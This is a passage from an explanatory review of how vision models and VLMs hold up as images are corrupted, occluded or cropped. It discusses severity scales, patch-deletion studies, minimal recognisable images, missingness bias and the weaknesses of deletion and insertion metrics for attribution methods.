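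The method also counts "yes" answers rather than correct ones, so a model that tends to answer "yes" gets a low threshold without detecting patterns any better. The fitted formula has no floor, so it can't represent a model that reports patterns in blank images. The usual solution in psychophysics is to show two images and ask which one contains the pattern, so that a tendency to answer "yes" gives no advantage. The lowest contrast above zero was about 0.005, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 200, and any higher sensitivity would have to be extrapolated.

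### Severity labels do not share a scale

Unlike contrast, an alteration like frost has no natural unit. For VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues chose the low, mid and high settings of each alteration so that the images look steadily worse. They tested 11 VLMs with openly available weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters. The main results cover nine of these, leaving out two versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering.

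The labels rank settings only within one alteration. In the earlier comparison, for example, models lost 8.1 points under low glass blur but only 1.6 under high darkening. "High" darkening multiplies the brightness of each pixel by 0.1, while "low" glass blur uses a smoothing width of 0.5, and these two numbers are not on a common scale. If Saxena and colleagues had labelled the same blur "high", the models would have lost just as many points, but the result would not seem surprising.

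The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. In a breakdown by model family, the three Qwen models lost an average of 4.0 points at the high brightness setting, so the overall average can be 1.6 only if the other six models lost an average of just 0.4. But even the Qwen models lost more with low glass blur, at 7.0 points.

A tester can report the actual settings instead of the labels. The following table gives them for the three Qwen models, whose clean accuracy on MMBench averaged 89.8 percent. The last column shows where they would fall below a required accuracy of 80 percent, a drop of more than 9.8 points.

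| Alteration | Settings (low, mid, high) | Drop in points | Boundary for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging by interpolation | 1.5, 3 and 6 times | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | between 1.5 and 3 times |
| Elastic warping | strength 30, 80, 180 | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | between 80 and 180 |
| Zoom blur | factor 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | between 0.06 and 0.10 |
| Glass blur | width 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | not reached |
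| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50, 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | not reached |

These intervals are wide because three settings are too few to locate a boundary precisely. They are still more useful than the labels, since anyone who knows how much their software enlarges images can check whether the model is still reliable at that enlargement. The section on size covers why enlargement is so harmful.

The level at which models stop being reliable also differs between them in ways that size doesn't explain. At the high setting of shot noise, the grain typical of photographs taken in poor light, Gemma lost 12.9 points and the InternVL models lost 12.4, while the Qwen models lost only 5.1 and the Molmo models 5.6.

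Extra reasoning did not prevent accuracy from falling. On the clean MMMU-Pro questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0 percent and the ordinary version 35.2 percent. With the strongest enlargement, they scored 26.9 and 26.3 percent, so the reasoning version's lead shrank from almost 15 points to less than one. A tester who required 30 percent accuracy would pass both versions on clean images and fail both at this setting.

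### Whether harm rises with severity

Glass blur did the most harm at its lowest setting. This finding is separate from the comparison with darkening because it concerns a single alteration. A model that does worse at a lower setting than at a higher one may have no single level at which it stops being reliable.

The evidence is good that glass blur did less harm at higher settings. The average drop in accuracy shrank from low to mid to high on both MMBench and MMMU-Pro, and on MMBench all four model families lost more accuracy at the low setting than at the high one. Gemma's accuracy fell by 10.7 points at the low setting and 5.5 at the high one. For the Qwen models, the two drops differed by 2.9 points, or about 25 of the 869 questions.

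The scale may be the cause. Glass blur usually shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the image, but Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the smoothing as a setting. If the shuffling stayed the same, more smoothing may have softened the jagged edges it created. The images would then be easier for the model even though they looked worse to a person.

Saxena and colleagues claim more broadly that severity is an unreliable guide for many alterations. The drop shrank at least once from one severity setting to the next in 30.2 percent of pairs of model and alteration on MMBench, and in 56.1 percent on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and drop, which is 1 when the drop grows at every step, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

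These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any reversal counts, even one caused by a single question. Many alterations are nearly harmless. At the low setting, the alteration lowered the MMBench score by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and alteration. If an alteration has no effect at any setting, the order of its three drops is random, and five of the six possible orders contain a reversal. A high rate of reversals may therefore just mean that many alterations have no effect. This would also explain why reversals are more common on MMMU-Pro, where the models depend less on the images.

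Saxena and colleagues argue that the reversals can't be due to sampling, because they fix the random seed for every image. But fixing the seed only makes each alteration repeatable. The 869 questions are still a sample, and the order of the drops could change with a different 869. A fairer check would use McNemar's test to compare a model's answers to each question at the low and high settings.

Across the whole benchmark, harm rises with severity. On MMBench, the number of combinations that lost more than 10 points went from 2 at the low setting to 9 at the middle and 38 at the high. For most alterations, testers can therefore reasonably look for a single boundary, as long as they also check some milder settings.

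### Controlling the scale

A tester can design a sweep so that a reversal is harder to blame on the images. If a program draws new random noise for every severity, for example, a speck may cover an important detail at the mild setting but not at the strong one.

Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, avoided this by using the same noise pattern for an image at every strength. Their 680 test images are computer-drawn scenes from geometry and physics, such as stacks of blocks and gear trains, each with five questions. A program adds random noise to the brightness of each pixel, with a standard deviation of 15, 25 or 40 on a scale from 0 to 255. To keep the pattern the same, it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time. It also adds the same number to a pixel's red, green and blue values, because coloured specks might look like content. The patterns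 don't match exactly in pure white or black areas, because the program cuts off values above 255 or below 0.

They also checked that the images stayed readable. For each of the 34 types of scene, they looked at one example at all four noise levels, including no noise, and judged whether a person could still find the information needed to answer the question. They would have left out any unreadable combination, but all 136 passed. This is a quick way to catch a setting that destroys the evidence, but it is less thorough than measuring human accuracy because it relies on a yes-or-no judgement of one example per condition.

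All ten current models tested scored lower with the strongest noise than on clean images, seven of them by 2.6 points or less. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 1.4 points higher with mild noise than with none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost the most, falling from 62.4 percent on clean images to 59.9, 58.6 and 56.2 percent as the noise increased.

The noise level at which a model stops being reliable is hard to locate when accuracy falls slowly, as it does here. If the requirement were 60 percent accuracy, Claude Opus 5 would pass on clean images and narrowly fail at a noise level of 15. But with 3,400 questions per level, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of at least 1.6 points, so the level at which it drops below 60 percent could be anywhere from about 5 to 25.

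A small drop in accuracy can also be enough to bring a model down to its floor, the score it would get by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. That floor was about 34 percent. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, fell from 38.7 to 34.4 percent, losing only 4.3 points but nearly all of its accuracy above that level.

### People as a yardstick

Researchers also have to justify the accuracy they require, and many argue that if a person can still recognise the object, the model should too. The limit of 0.84 that Hu and colleagues set for artificial frost is a requirement of this kind.

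*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) provides a widely used set of human data. People and networks sorted the same photographs, altered in 12 ways at several strengths, into 16 categories. People gave about 83,000 answers. The standard networks in the comparison, such as VGG-19, are now far out of date.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, reused these data and a later set to ask whether networks fail more suddenly than people. They compared people with 18 networks, using tables that show which categories each observer mistook for which others. From each table they estimated how much information about the right category the answers must carry to keep errors at a given level. This relationship forms a curve, and they used its curvature to measure how abruptly performance fails. If the curvature is low, performance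 declines gradually as information is lost. If it is high, performance holds up for a while and then collapses.

Most families of networks had a higher curvature than people, typically 1.3 to 2.2 times as high, but vision transformers did not differ reliably from people. CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, was about as accurate as people but still had a higher curvature. If this measure is right, a model can match people's average accuracy and still have a much more sudden boundary.

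However, curvature is calculated from the pattern of confusions, not from the decline in accuracy. When Caglar and colleagues compared the two, higher curvature went with a more sudden loss of accuracy for alterations that add noise, but a more gradual loss for other alterations. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) also found in a companion paper, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, that curvature depends strongly on accuracy. The evidence that people fail more gradually than networks is therefore suggestive at best.

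The companion paper has a firmer result about one-way confusions, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People had them in 71 percent of category pairs and networks in only 54 percent, but they were more than three times as strong in the networks. When images got worse, the networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few categories, which differed depending on the alteration.

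A sweep should include images from many categories, and the tester should look at the accuracy for each one. If a sweep used only photographs of dogs, a model that answers "dog" whenever it can't classify an image would seem reliable at every severity.

*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Walker, 2026), a news report on the Swiss site watson, describes research in which people reliably recognised objects and living things from rough silhouettes, while AI systems struggled. To find how much detail a model needs to be reliable, a tester would have to remove the detail in steps.

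However, human limits can be too low or too high a requirement for a machine. On LAION-C, the best models that Li and colleagues tested matched or beat the best human observers, so a model could meet the human standard and still be much worse than its competitors. Similarly, a car that can't detect pedestrians in the dark isn't safe just because human drivers miss them too. But a camera that sorts parcels under fixed lamps doesn't need to match people's ability to see through frost, because frost will never appear in its images.

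Human data are still useful for checking that altered images support their labels, and so for deciding how far a sweep can go. They don't determine how accurate the model has to be within that range.

The required accuracy can instead come from the cost of mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company 20 times as much as passing the image to an employee, who always gets it right. If the model is right with probability $p$, accepting its answer costs $20(1-p)$ on average, and passing the image on costs 1. Accepting is cheaper only if $p$ is above 95 percent. The boundary condition is then the severity at which the model's accuracy falls below 95 percent, and beyond it the company should send every image to the employee.

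## Hiding and cropping parts of an image

Unlike effects such as frost, hiding part of an image has a natural unit of severity, which is the share of the image that the model can't see. But the same share can be hidden in different ways. A tester who hides half of a dog photograph can use one large block or thousands of specks, and the hidden half can contain the dog or only the lawn around it. These choices can greatly change a model's boundary condition.

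### Amount, grain and place

The grain is the size of the pieces that are hidden. Suppose a tester divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a dog into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and the dog takes up 40 of them. If the tester blacks out 98 squares at random, about 20 of the dog's squares stay visible, and the number rarely falls outside the range from 14 to 26. If a single block covers the same area, the dog may be fully visible or completely hidden, depending on where the block is placed. Accuracy at 50 percent coverage then depends heavily on how often the block misses the dog.

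To hide half of the dog instead of half of the photograph, the tester needs the dog's outline, either drawn by hand or estimated by a second model. Severity then means the share of the object that is hidden, rather than the share of the image. Hiding half of this dog removes 20 squares, or about 10 percent of the image, so results on the two scales don't belong on the same axis.

A tester can also hide the pieces that matter most to the model. In *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Lu (2023) used search methods to find these pieces and could fool classifiers by hiding fewer than 10 percent of the pixels. This is a worst case for a particular model, whereas random deletion shows the effect of hiding pieces that weren't chosen to fool it. The section on adversarial tests discusses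 the worst case further.

What the tester puts in place of the missing pixels matters as well, and the next section deals with that choice.

### The sliding occluder

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used deletion to find out which parts of a photograph a network relies on. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. If $I$ is the image, $y$ the correct class and $I_{u,v}$ the image with the square at position $(u,v)$, the loss at that position is

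$$D(u,v) = p(y \mid I) - p(y \mid I_{u,v})$$

Plotting $D$ over all positions maps where deletion harms the prediction. A square 56 pixels wide, moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image, has 22 positions in each direction, so one map takes 484 runs of the model. One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top answer changed to "tennis ball".

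The map varies only the position of the square, so it doesn't show the limits within which its results hold. It can also make important parts look unimportant. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, hiding only one of them has little effect. A bigger square in the same place might cover both and have a large effect. Testers should therefore make maps with squares of several sizes before concluding that a model ignores some part of an object.

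### Removing patches from transformers and convolutional networks

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues ran the best-known deletion sweep in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 squares, as above, and set a random selection of the squares to black. They repeated this with five random selections and averaged the results.

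With half of the squares removed, the convolutional network ResNet-50 got 0.1 percent of the photographs right, which is what guessing among the 1,000 classes would achieve. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, got 70 percent right. Transformers from the same family got about 60 percent right with 80 percent of the image missing, and the larger DeiT-B got 37 percent right with 90 percent missing.

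Naseer and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of whole and damaged images. With half the squares missing, DeiT-B's final representation had a correlation of 0.77 with the one for the whole image, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50. They explain the difference by saying that attention lets a transformer use whatever is still visible, wherever it is in the image. Attention maps from DeiT-B's later layers did concentrate on the uncovered squares.

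Missing content can't fully explain ResNet-50's large drop in accuracy, though. In another experiment, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel image. The whole object was still there, only smaller. DeiT-S got 62.9 percent right, while ResNet-50 got 5.4 percent. The black area, or the unusual position and size of the picture, was evidently enough to make ResNet-50 get most of the images wrong.

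Naseer and colleagues found that transformers handled occlusion better than the convolutional networks they tested, but convolution isn't necessarily the cause, because the training differed too. *MixPro* (2023) trained DeiT-S with a different way of mixing images and repeated the patch-removal test. This version was more accurate than the ordinary DeiT-S at every level of occlusion. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* covered about a quarter of the image with horizontal lines. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, was about as robust as the transformers, while ResNet did far worse.

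They also removed squares from the object or the background, using a model called DINO to estimate how much information about the foreground each square held. These results are hard to compare with random removal because half of the foreground information may be in only 10 percent of the pixels, so removing "50 percent" can black out very different amounts of the image. DeiT-B's accuracy was 81.7 percent on whole images and 75.5 percent with a random half removed. For the two targeted removals it was 68.1 and 71.3 percent, but the caption for these figures contradicts the paper's definitions of the two conditions, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which condition.

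### One block or many specks

In his MIT thesis, Lu varied both how much of an image was hidden and the size of the hidden pieces, from large chunks down to single dots, and tested people and models on the results. When the amount hidden was the same, pretrained models did worst with medium-sized pieces and better with very large or very small ones. People showed nearly the same U-shaped pattern, which surprised Lu because people and models process images so differently. A plausible explanation is that small dots leave some of every part visible, which preserves the overall shape, and large chunks leave some parts whole, while medium-sized pieces can break up both the outline and the parts.

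Naseer and colleagues, by contrast, found that with half of the image missing, their models generally did worse when the missing parts were random single pixels than when they were squares. This is expected for a transformer, because black squares that line up with its patches leave half of the visual tokens intact, whereas random missing pixels damage all 196.

Alignment did matter, as transformers coped better when the sides of the removed squares were multiples of the patch size. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the black squares off the patch grid, the transformers stayed ahead of ResNet-50, but the largest of them, ViT-L, lost a lot of accuracy. When most of the image was removed in squares 56 pixels wide, the transformers' advantage shrank considerably, probably because the remaining squares often showed nothing that identified the object.

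Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, found that models fall especially far behind people under diffuse occlusion, where the object shows through gaps in something like a fence or foliage. Models built on convolutional networks were affected most.

A statement such as "reliable up to 50 percent occlusion" is incomplete unless it also gives the size of the hidden patches. In Swingler's test, ResNet-50's accuracy fell below 50 percent when small black rectangles covered only 3 percent of the pixels. Someone who wants to know whether a camera will work behind a wire fence learns little from tests that hide part of the image with one big square.

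### People against models

*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) found that people could still recognise objects under extreme occlusion but convolutional networks could not. By 2025, some networks could do this too. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) asked 27 people and 24 networks to sort photographs into 16 categories. Randomly placed circles covered parts of the photographs, leaving between 7 and 100 percent visible in eight steps. Networks trained on images together with text matched or beat the people on the occluded photographs, while most networks trained on images alone lost accuracy steeply.

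The people saw each photograph for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted their visual processing, so they might have outperformed the networks with more time. The role of language is also uncertain. One of the networks that beat the human average was trained without text on more than 100 million images, so the amount of data may explain much of the advantage. Tousi and colleagues call some of the networks vision-language models, but these are image encoders with an added classifier and do not answer questions in text.

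The networks trained with text tended to make sensible mistakes, such as confusing dogs with bears. Many of the others kept answering "clock" or "bottle", objects with features that resemble the round masks, which means they were partly classifying the masks themselves.

An occluder can thus do harm in two ways, by hiding the object and by adding something misleading. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2025) describes a test that separates the two. A program draws a cloud-shaped mask over a chosen share of a photograph and fills it with foliage, smoke, rubble or plain grey. The same mask hides the same part of the object whether it is filled with foliage or grey, so any additional harm from foliage comes from its appearance. A later paper, also titled *OASIC* (2026), reports that foliage and rubble did more harm than smoke or grey.

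Gijzen and colleagues based a remedy on this. Their system detects the occluder, paints it grey, estimates how much of the image is covered and passes the image to a model trained at about that level of coverage. The system's area under the curve of accuracy against coverage was 16.65 points higher than that of a model trained only on unobstructed photographs. It needs several models because a model trained at one level of coverage tended to do poorly at others. The evidence is thin, however, since there were only 41 test photographs, all of tanks, and a single photograph changes accuracy at a given coverage by 2.4 points. The area under the curve is also an average, so it doesn't show the boundary condition.

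In the newest experiment, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) varied the colour of the occluder (*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*). They covered half the area of 80 photographs with stripes that were black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the scene behind it, which makes the stripes work like camouflage. Each person saw a striped photograph for 150 milliseconds, then an unobstructed one, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

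| Stripes | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0 |
| Black | 87.4 |
| Colour of the object | 87.1 |
| Colour of the scene | 85.5 |

Stripes of every colour lowered the 165 participants' accuracy, but the choice of colour made little difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference between colours was that people scored 1.9 points higher with black stripes than with scene-coloured ones. King and colleagues found that older convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG instead did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones. Most transformers resembled people, but the differences were small.

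The networks differed much more in how well they coped with stripes overall. One transformer, ViT-B/16, classified 71 of the 80 photographs correctly in every condition, while ResNet-101 did so for only 18. Most transformers also did worst with diagonal stripes, and King and colleagues think this may be related to how stripes cut across patches. With 80 photographs, an accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so the smaller differences between colours and directions may be due to chance. The paper is new, but the networks it tests date from 2014 to 2022.

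### Counting objects behind a box

In all these tests, the model only has to recognise what is still visible. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can work out what is hidden. Each image shows objects in a regular pattern, such as cups in a grid, with a black box over some of them. The model has to give the total number of objects, including the hidden ones, which it can infer by assuming that the pattern continues behind the box.

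The benchmark has 924 real photographs and 1,250 computer-drawn images of dots and squares. For a true count $t_i$ and an answer $a_i$, the error is the average over all $n$ images of the difference between the two divided by their sum, in percent:

$$\mathrm{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{|a_i - t_i|}{a_i + t_i}$$

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 23 as the number of bottle caps in an image with 19. Its error on that image was 4/42, or 9.5 percent. An answer without a usable number counts as an error of 100 percent.

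| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Drawn, no box | Drawn, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |

The box raised every model's error, by an average of 6.3 points on photographs and 4.9 on drawn images. Most of the error was present even without the box, so these models were mainly bad at counting. Three students who counted in 100 images of each kind with the box had errors of 3.8 percent on photographs and 0.9 percent on drawn images.

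A counter that counted every visible object correctly would still miss those behind the box. The drawn images average 10 objects, 2.73 of them hidden, so this counter would answer about 7.27 and have an error of roughly 16 percent. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had lower errors, so they probably inferred some of the hidden objects. The photographs average 61 objects, 14 of them hidden, so the same counter would have an error of roughly 13 percent, and none of the four VLMs beat it. Pothiraj and colleagues also tested CountGD, a real model trained to count visible objects. On the 149 photographs it had not seen in training, its error rose from 3.2 to 10.3 percent when the box was added, which was still lower than the VLMs' errors.

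To separate the two difficulties, the researchers gave the VLMs the positions of the objects as text. Providing the positions of the visible objects lowered the error substantially, which points to poor counting from images. Providing the positions of the hidden objects did too, which suggests that the models also had trouble continuing the pattern.

The comparison between images with and without the box is not perfectly controlled, because Pothiraj and colleagues tried ten prompts for each model and chose the best one separately for each version of the images. The wording of the question therefore changed along with the image. All four VLMs are from 2024, so the sizes of their errors are now mainly of historical interest.

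### Shrinking the visible region

A tester can also keep cropping an image of a whole object until recognition fails. Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari (2016) did this with people in *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* to find the smallest recognisable pieces of an image.

The search forms a tree that starts with a picture of the full object. If at least half of the people shown the picture recognise it, the experimenters make slightly reduced versions, called descendants, and show each one to new participants. Some descendants are crops that are 20 percent smaller, and another is the same picture at 20 percent lower resolution. The same rule then applies to each descendant. A branch ends at a minimal image, which is a picture that people recognise but none of whose descendants they recognise. If each crop has sides 20 percent shorter, it keeps 64 percent of the area, so five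 rounds of cropping leave about 11 percent of the original.

Surprisingly, people's recognition fell abruptly at the end of a branch. If 90 percent of people recognise the minimal image and 20 percent recognise its best descendant, the recognition gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), which re-examines the study, reports an average gap of 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for machine vision models on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features these models lacked.

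Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, adapted the search to networks. Each crop is cut into four smaller crops with 75 percent of its height and width, and a branch stops as soon as the network gets a crop wrong. Ullman and colleagues had many participants, but a network gives only one answer, so a chance error on one crop can end a branch. How often that might happen depends on how stable the network's answers are when the crop moves slightly.

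### Fragile regions

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested three convolutional networks (VGG-16, Inception and ResNet) on square regions of 500 ImageNet photographs. For each region size, they cut out every possible square, enlarged it to the network's input size and recorded whether the correct class was among the network's top five answers. They then compared each region with those produced by moving the square one pixel (a shift) or shortening its sides by two pixels within the same area (a shrink). They call a region a fragile recognition image if at least one of these changes turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

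The region size is the length of the square's side as a percentage of the photograph's shorter side. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a region at 20 percent measures 75 by 75 pixels and covers 3 percent of the picture. A region at 80 percent measures 300 by 300 pixels and covers 48 percent, though Srivastava and colleagues describe this size as almost the entire image.

For ResNet, the most affected of the three models, the paper reports that shrinking could flip almost one in 50 regions (2 percent) at the 80 percent size and almost two in 25 (8 percent) at the 20 percent size. That is a fourfold increase, but the paper calls it eightfold. Rounding can't explain the difference, since an eightfold increase would require 1 percent at the larger size or 16 percent at the smaller one. The fractions are probably more reliable, because "8 times" may be a slip for 8 percent, but the exact ratio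 remains uncertain.

About half of the flips go from wrong to right, so the share of regions with a harmful flip is closer to 1 percent at the large size and 4 percent at the small one. Any single shrink flips fewer still, because the count includes every region that at least one of the possible shrinks flips. Under the strictest definition, where every possible shrink has to flip the answer, about one in 250 regions at 20 percent was fragile for ResNet. Some of the increase at the small size occurs because two pixels are a bigger change to a small region, nearly 3 percent of a 75-pixel side but less than 1 percent of a 300-pixel side.

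Even so, a 300-pixel region has about 15,000 possible positions in this photograph, and at 2 percent of them, or about 300, trimming two pixels can change whether the network is right. Enlarging the crops didn't cause the flips, because regions that were already the right size gave the same results. The object's changed position wasn't the only cause either. When a complete picture moved by one pixel over a black background, a small network trained on tiny images changed its answer 75 percent of the time, and a design that ignores position reduced this to 10 percent. But about 65 percent of the smallest regions remained fragile when the edges of the crop moved instead. Moving a crop removes a line of pixels on one side and adds one on the other, and the network responds to that new content. Unlike in an adversarial example, nobody designs those pixels to mislead it.

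Training on crops reduced the number of fragile regions in the small network but did not eliminate them.

### Why networks can seem both gradual and abrupt

Ullman and colleagues found that networks' performance declines gradually where people's drops abruptly, while Srivastava and colleagues found abrupt failures in networks. These findings can both be true because the two studies used different crops.

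| Who selected the crops | Fall for people | Fall for networks |
|---|---|---|
| People (Ullman and colleagues) | 71 points | 14 points |
| Networks (Srivastava and colleagues) | 14.5 points | 56 points |

In each case, accuracy falls more for the observer that selected the crops. A search based on human responses finds the point where people start to fail, and there is no reason to expect networks to start failing at the same point. The networks also recognised few of the human minimal images to begin with, and the accuracy of a model that gets 20 percent of the larger crops right can't fall by more than 20 points.

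The second row is only a rough comparison, because it comes from 40 pairs of crops and compares a difference in people's accuracy with a difference in networks' confidence. The people also chose among only ten broad categories. But a direct comparison on six of Ullman's images supports the same explanation. The regions where networks were fragile overlapped with the human minimal images by less than 6 percent. People depended on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while many of the fragile regions contained mostly background.

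Averaging also makes abrupt failures look gradual. As with the psychometric curve, a network's average accuracy can decline gradually even if it fails suddenly on each photograph, as long as the crop size at which it fails varies between photographs.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, found a similar effect. They trained networks to classify small images from their single most informative square patch, and reduced the patch's width from 32 pixels to 2, two pixels at a time. In 3,492 of 5,000 images (70 percent), confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 in a single step. The patch size at which this happened varied widely, even within a category. Their method exaggerates the abruptness somewhat, because they trained a separate network for each patch size and took the largest of 15 steps for each image. Still, chance alone is unlikely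 to explain such large falls in so many images.

Nobody seems to have repeated these searches on models from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known how often a two-pixel trim changes a current VLM's answer. An exhaustive search would take about 15,000 questions for one photograph at one size, but a sample would be enough to estimate the rate. A tester could take one random region from each of 1,000 photographs, ask about it before and after the trim, and count how many answers change. If 2 percent changed, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points.

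## What deleting part of an image does and does not test

Suppose a tester covers the dog's head in every photograph with a black square, and a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent. A black square might lower accuracy wherever the tester puts it, so the drop doesn't establish the usual conclusion that the model needed the head. If accuracy had stayed at 90 percent, the model might have been inferring "dog" from the lawn or the wording of the question. And if nothing outside the head identified the animal, the model should have declined to answer, which is scored as an error when measuring accuracy.

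### What the fill adds

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so deleting a region of an image means replacing it with something else, called the fill. Common fills are black, grey, random noise and a blurred copy of the region. The network processes a black patch like any other image content, although people take it to mean that something is missing.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. On whole photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes. With half of the patches black, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was partly classifying the mask. Jain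 and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

Jain and colleagues also checked whether lost evidence could explain the errors. If it could, blacking out the least relevant patches first should do little harm at the start, but ResNet-50's answers changed quickly even then. The researchers compared the new answers with the original ones using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that puts related things close together. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new answers had largely lost any connection to the picture.

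With a vision transformer, the tester can drop the visual tokens for a region instead of painting over it, so the model processes only the remaining tokens. When Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, most of its predictions stayed the same. ResNet-50 classified one photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug".

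This comparison changes both the model and the method of deletion, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The transformers that Naseer and colleagues tested did far better than ResNet-50 even with black squares, so some of ViT-S's advantage probably doesn't come from dropping tokens.

Another remedy is to train the model on images with missing patches. ResNet-50 became much more stable when Jain and colleagues retrained it with half of the patches removed, while ViT-S hardly changed. But retraining produces a different network, so the results don't show whether the original one needed the missing patches.

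Missingness bias also affects tools that use deletion to explain a model's answers. One widely used tool, LIME, hides many combinations of regions and scores each region by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. Hiding the top-ranked regions also changed ResNet-50's answers about as fast as hiding random ones, so the black fill affected the answers more than the loss of any particular region did. For ViT-S, hiding the top-ranked regions did change the answers faster than hiding random ones.

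### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution method, such as LIME, scores parts of an image by their importance to a prediction. The result is often shown as a heat map, and researchers use deletion to check whether the map is right. RISE, an attribution method from 2018, came with two such tests. In the deletion test, a program replaces pixels with a fill, starting with the most important ones according to the map, and records the probability of the class at each step. If $I_k$ is the image after $k$ of $n$ steps and $y$ is the class, the deletion score is approximately the average height of this curve:

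$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} p(y \mid I_k)$$

A low score is good, because the probability should fall quickly if the map ranks the pixels that matter most first. For example, if the probability of "dog" goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 in four steps, the score is 0.35. With a worse map, it might go from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, for a score of 0.53. The insertion test starts with only fill and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

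In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the same network and changed only the fill that replaced the deleted pixels, yet the ranking of the methods changed considerably. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method rank first by choosing a suitable fill.

Even a very simple model has this problem. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, where black is 0 and white is 1. Pixel A has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9, and pixel B has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.5. The table shows how much the output falls when a tester replaces each pixel.

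| Fill | Replacing A | Replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 2 × 0 = 0 |

B seems slightly more important with a black fill, but seems not to matter with a grey fill because it was already that shade of grey. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for weighted sums. Methods that in effect multiply each pixel's weight by its brightness get the best deletion score with a black fill, while those that use only the weight do so when the fill is added noise.

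The insertion test ranked the methods more consistently across 11 fills, but it did so because it mostly measures how quickly a method returns the image to the range that is normal for the network. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each image was by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. The deletion test gets most of its score from images that are still fairly normal, so it could work well with a fill that reliably removes information.

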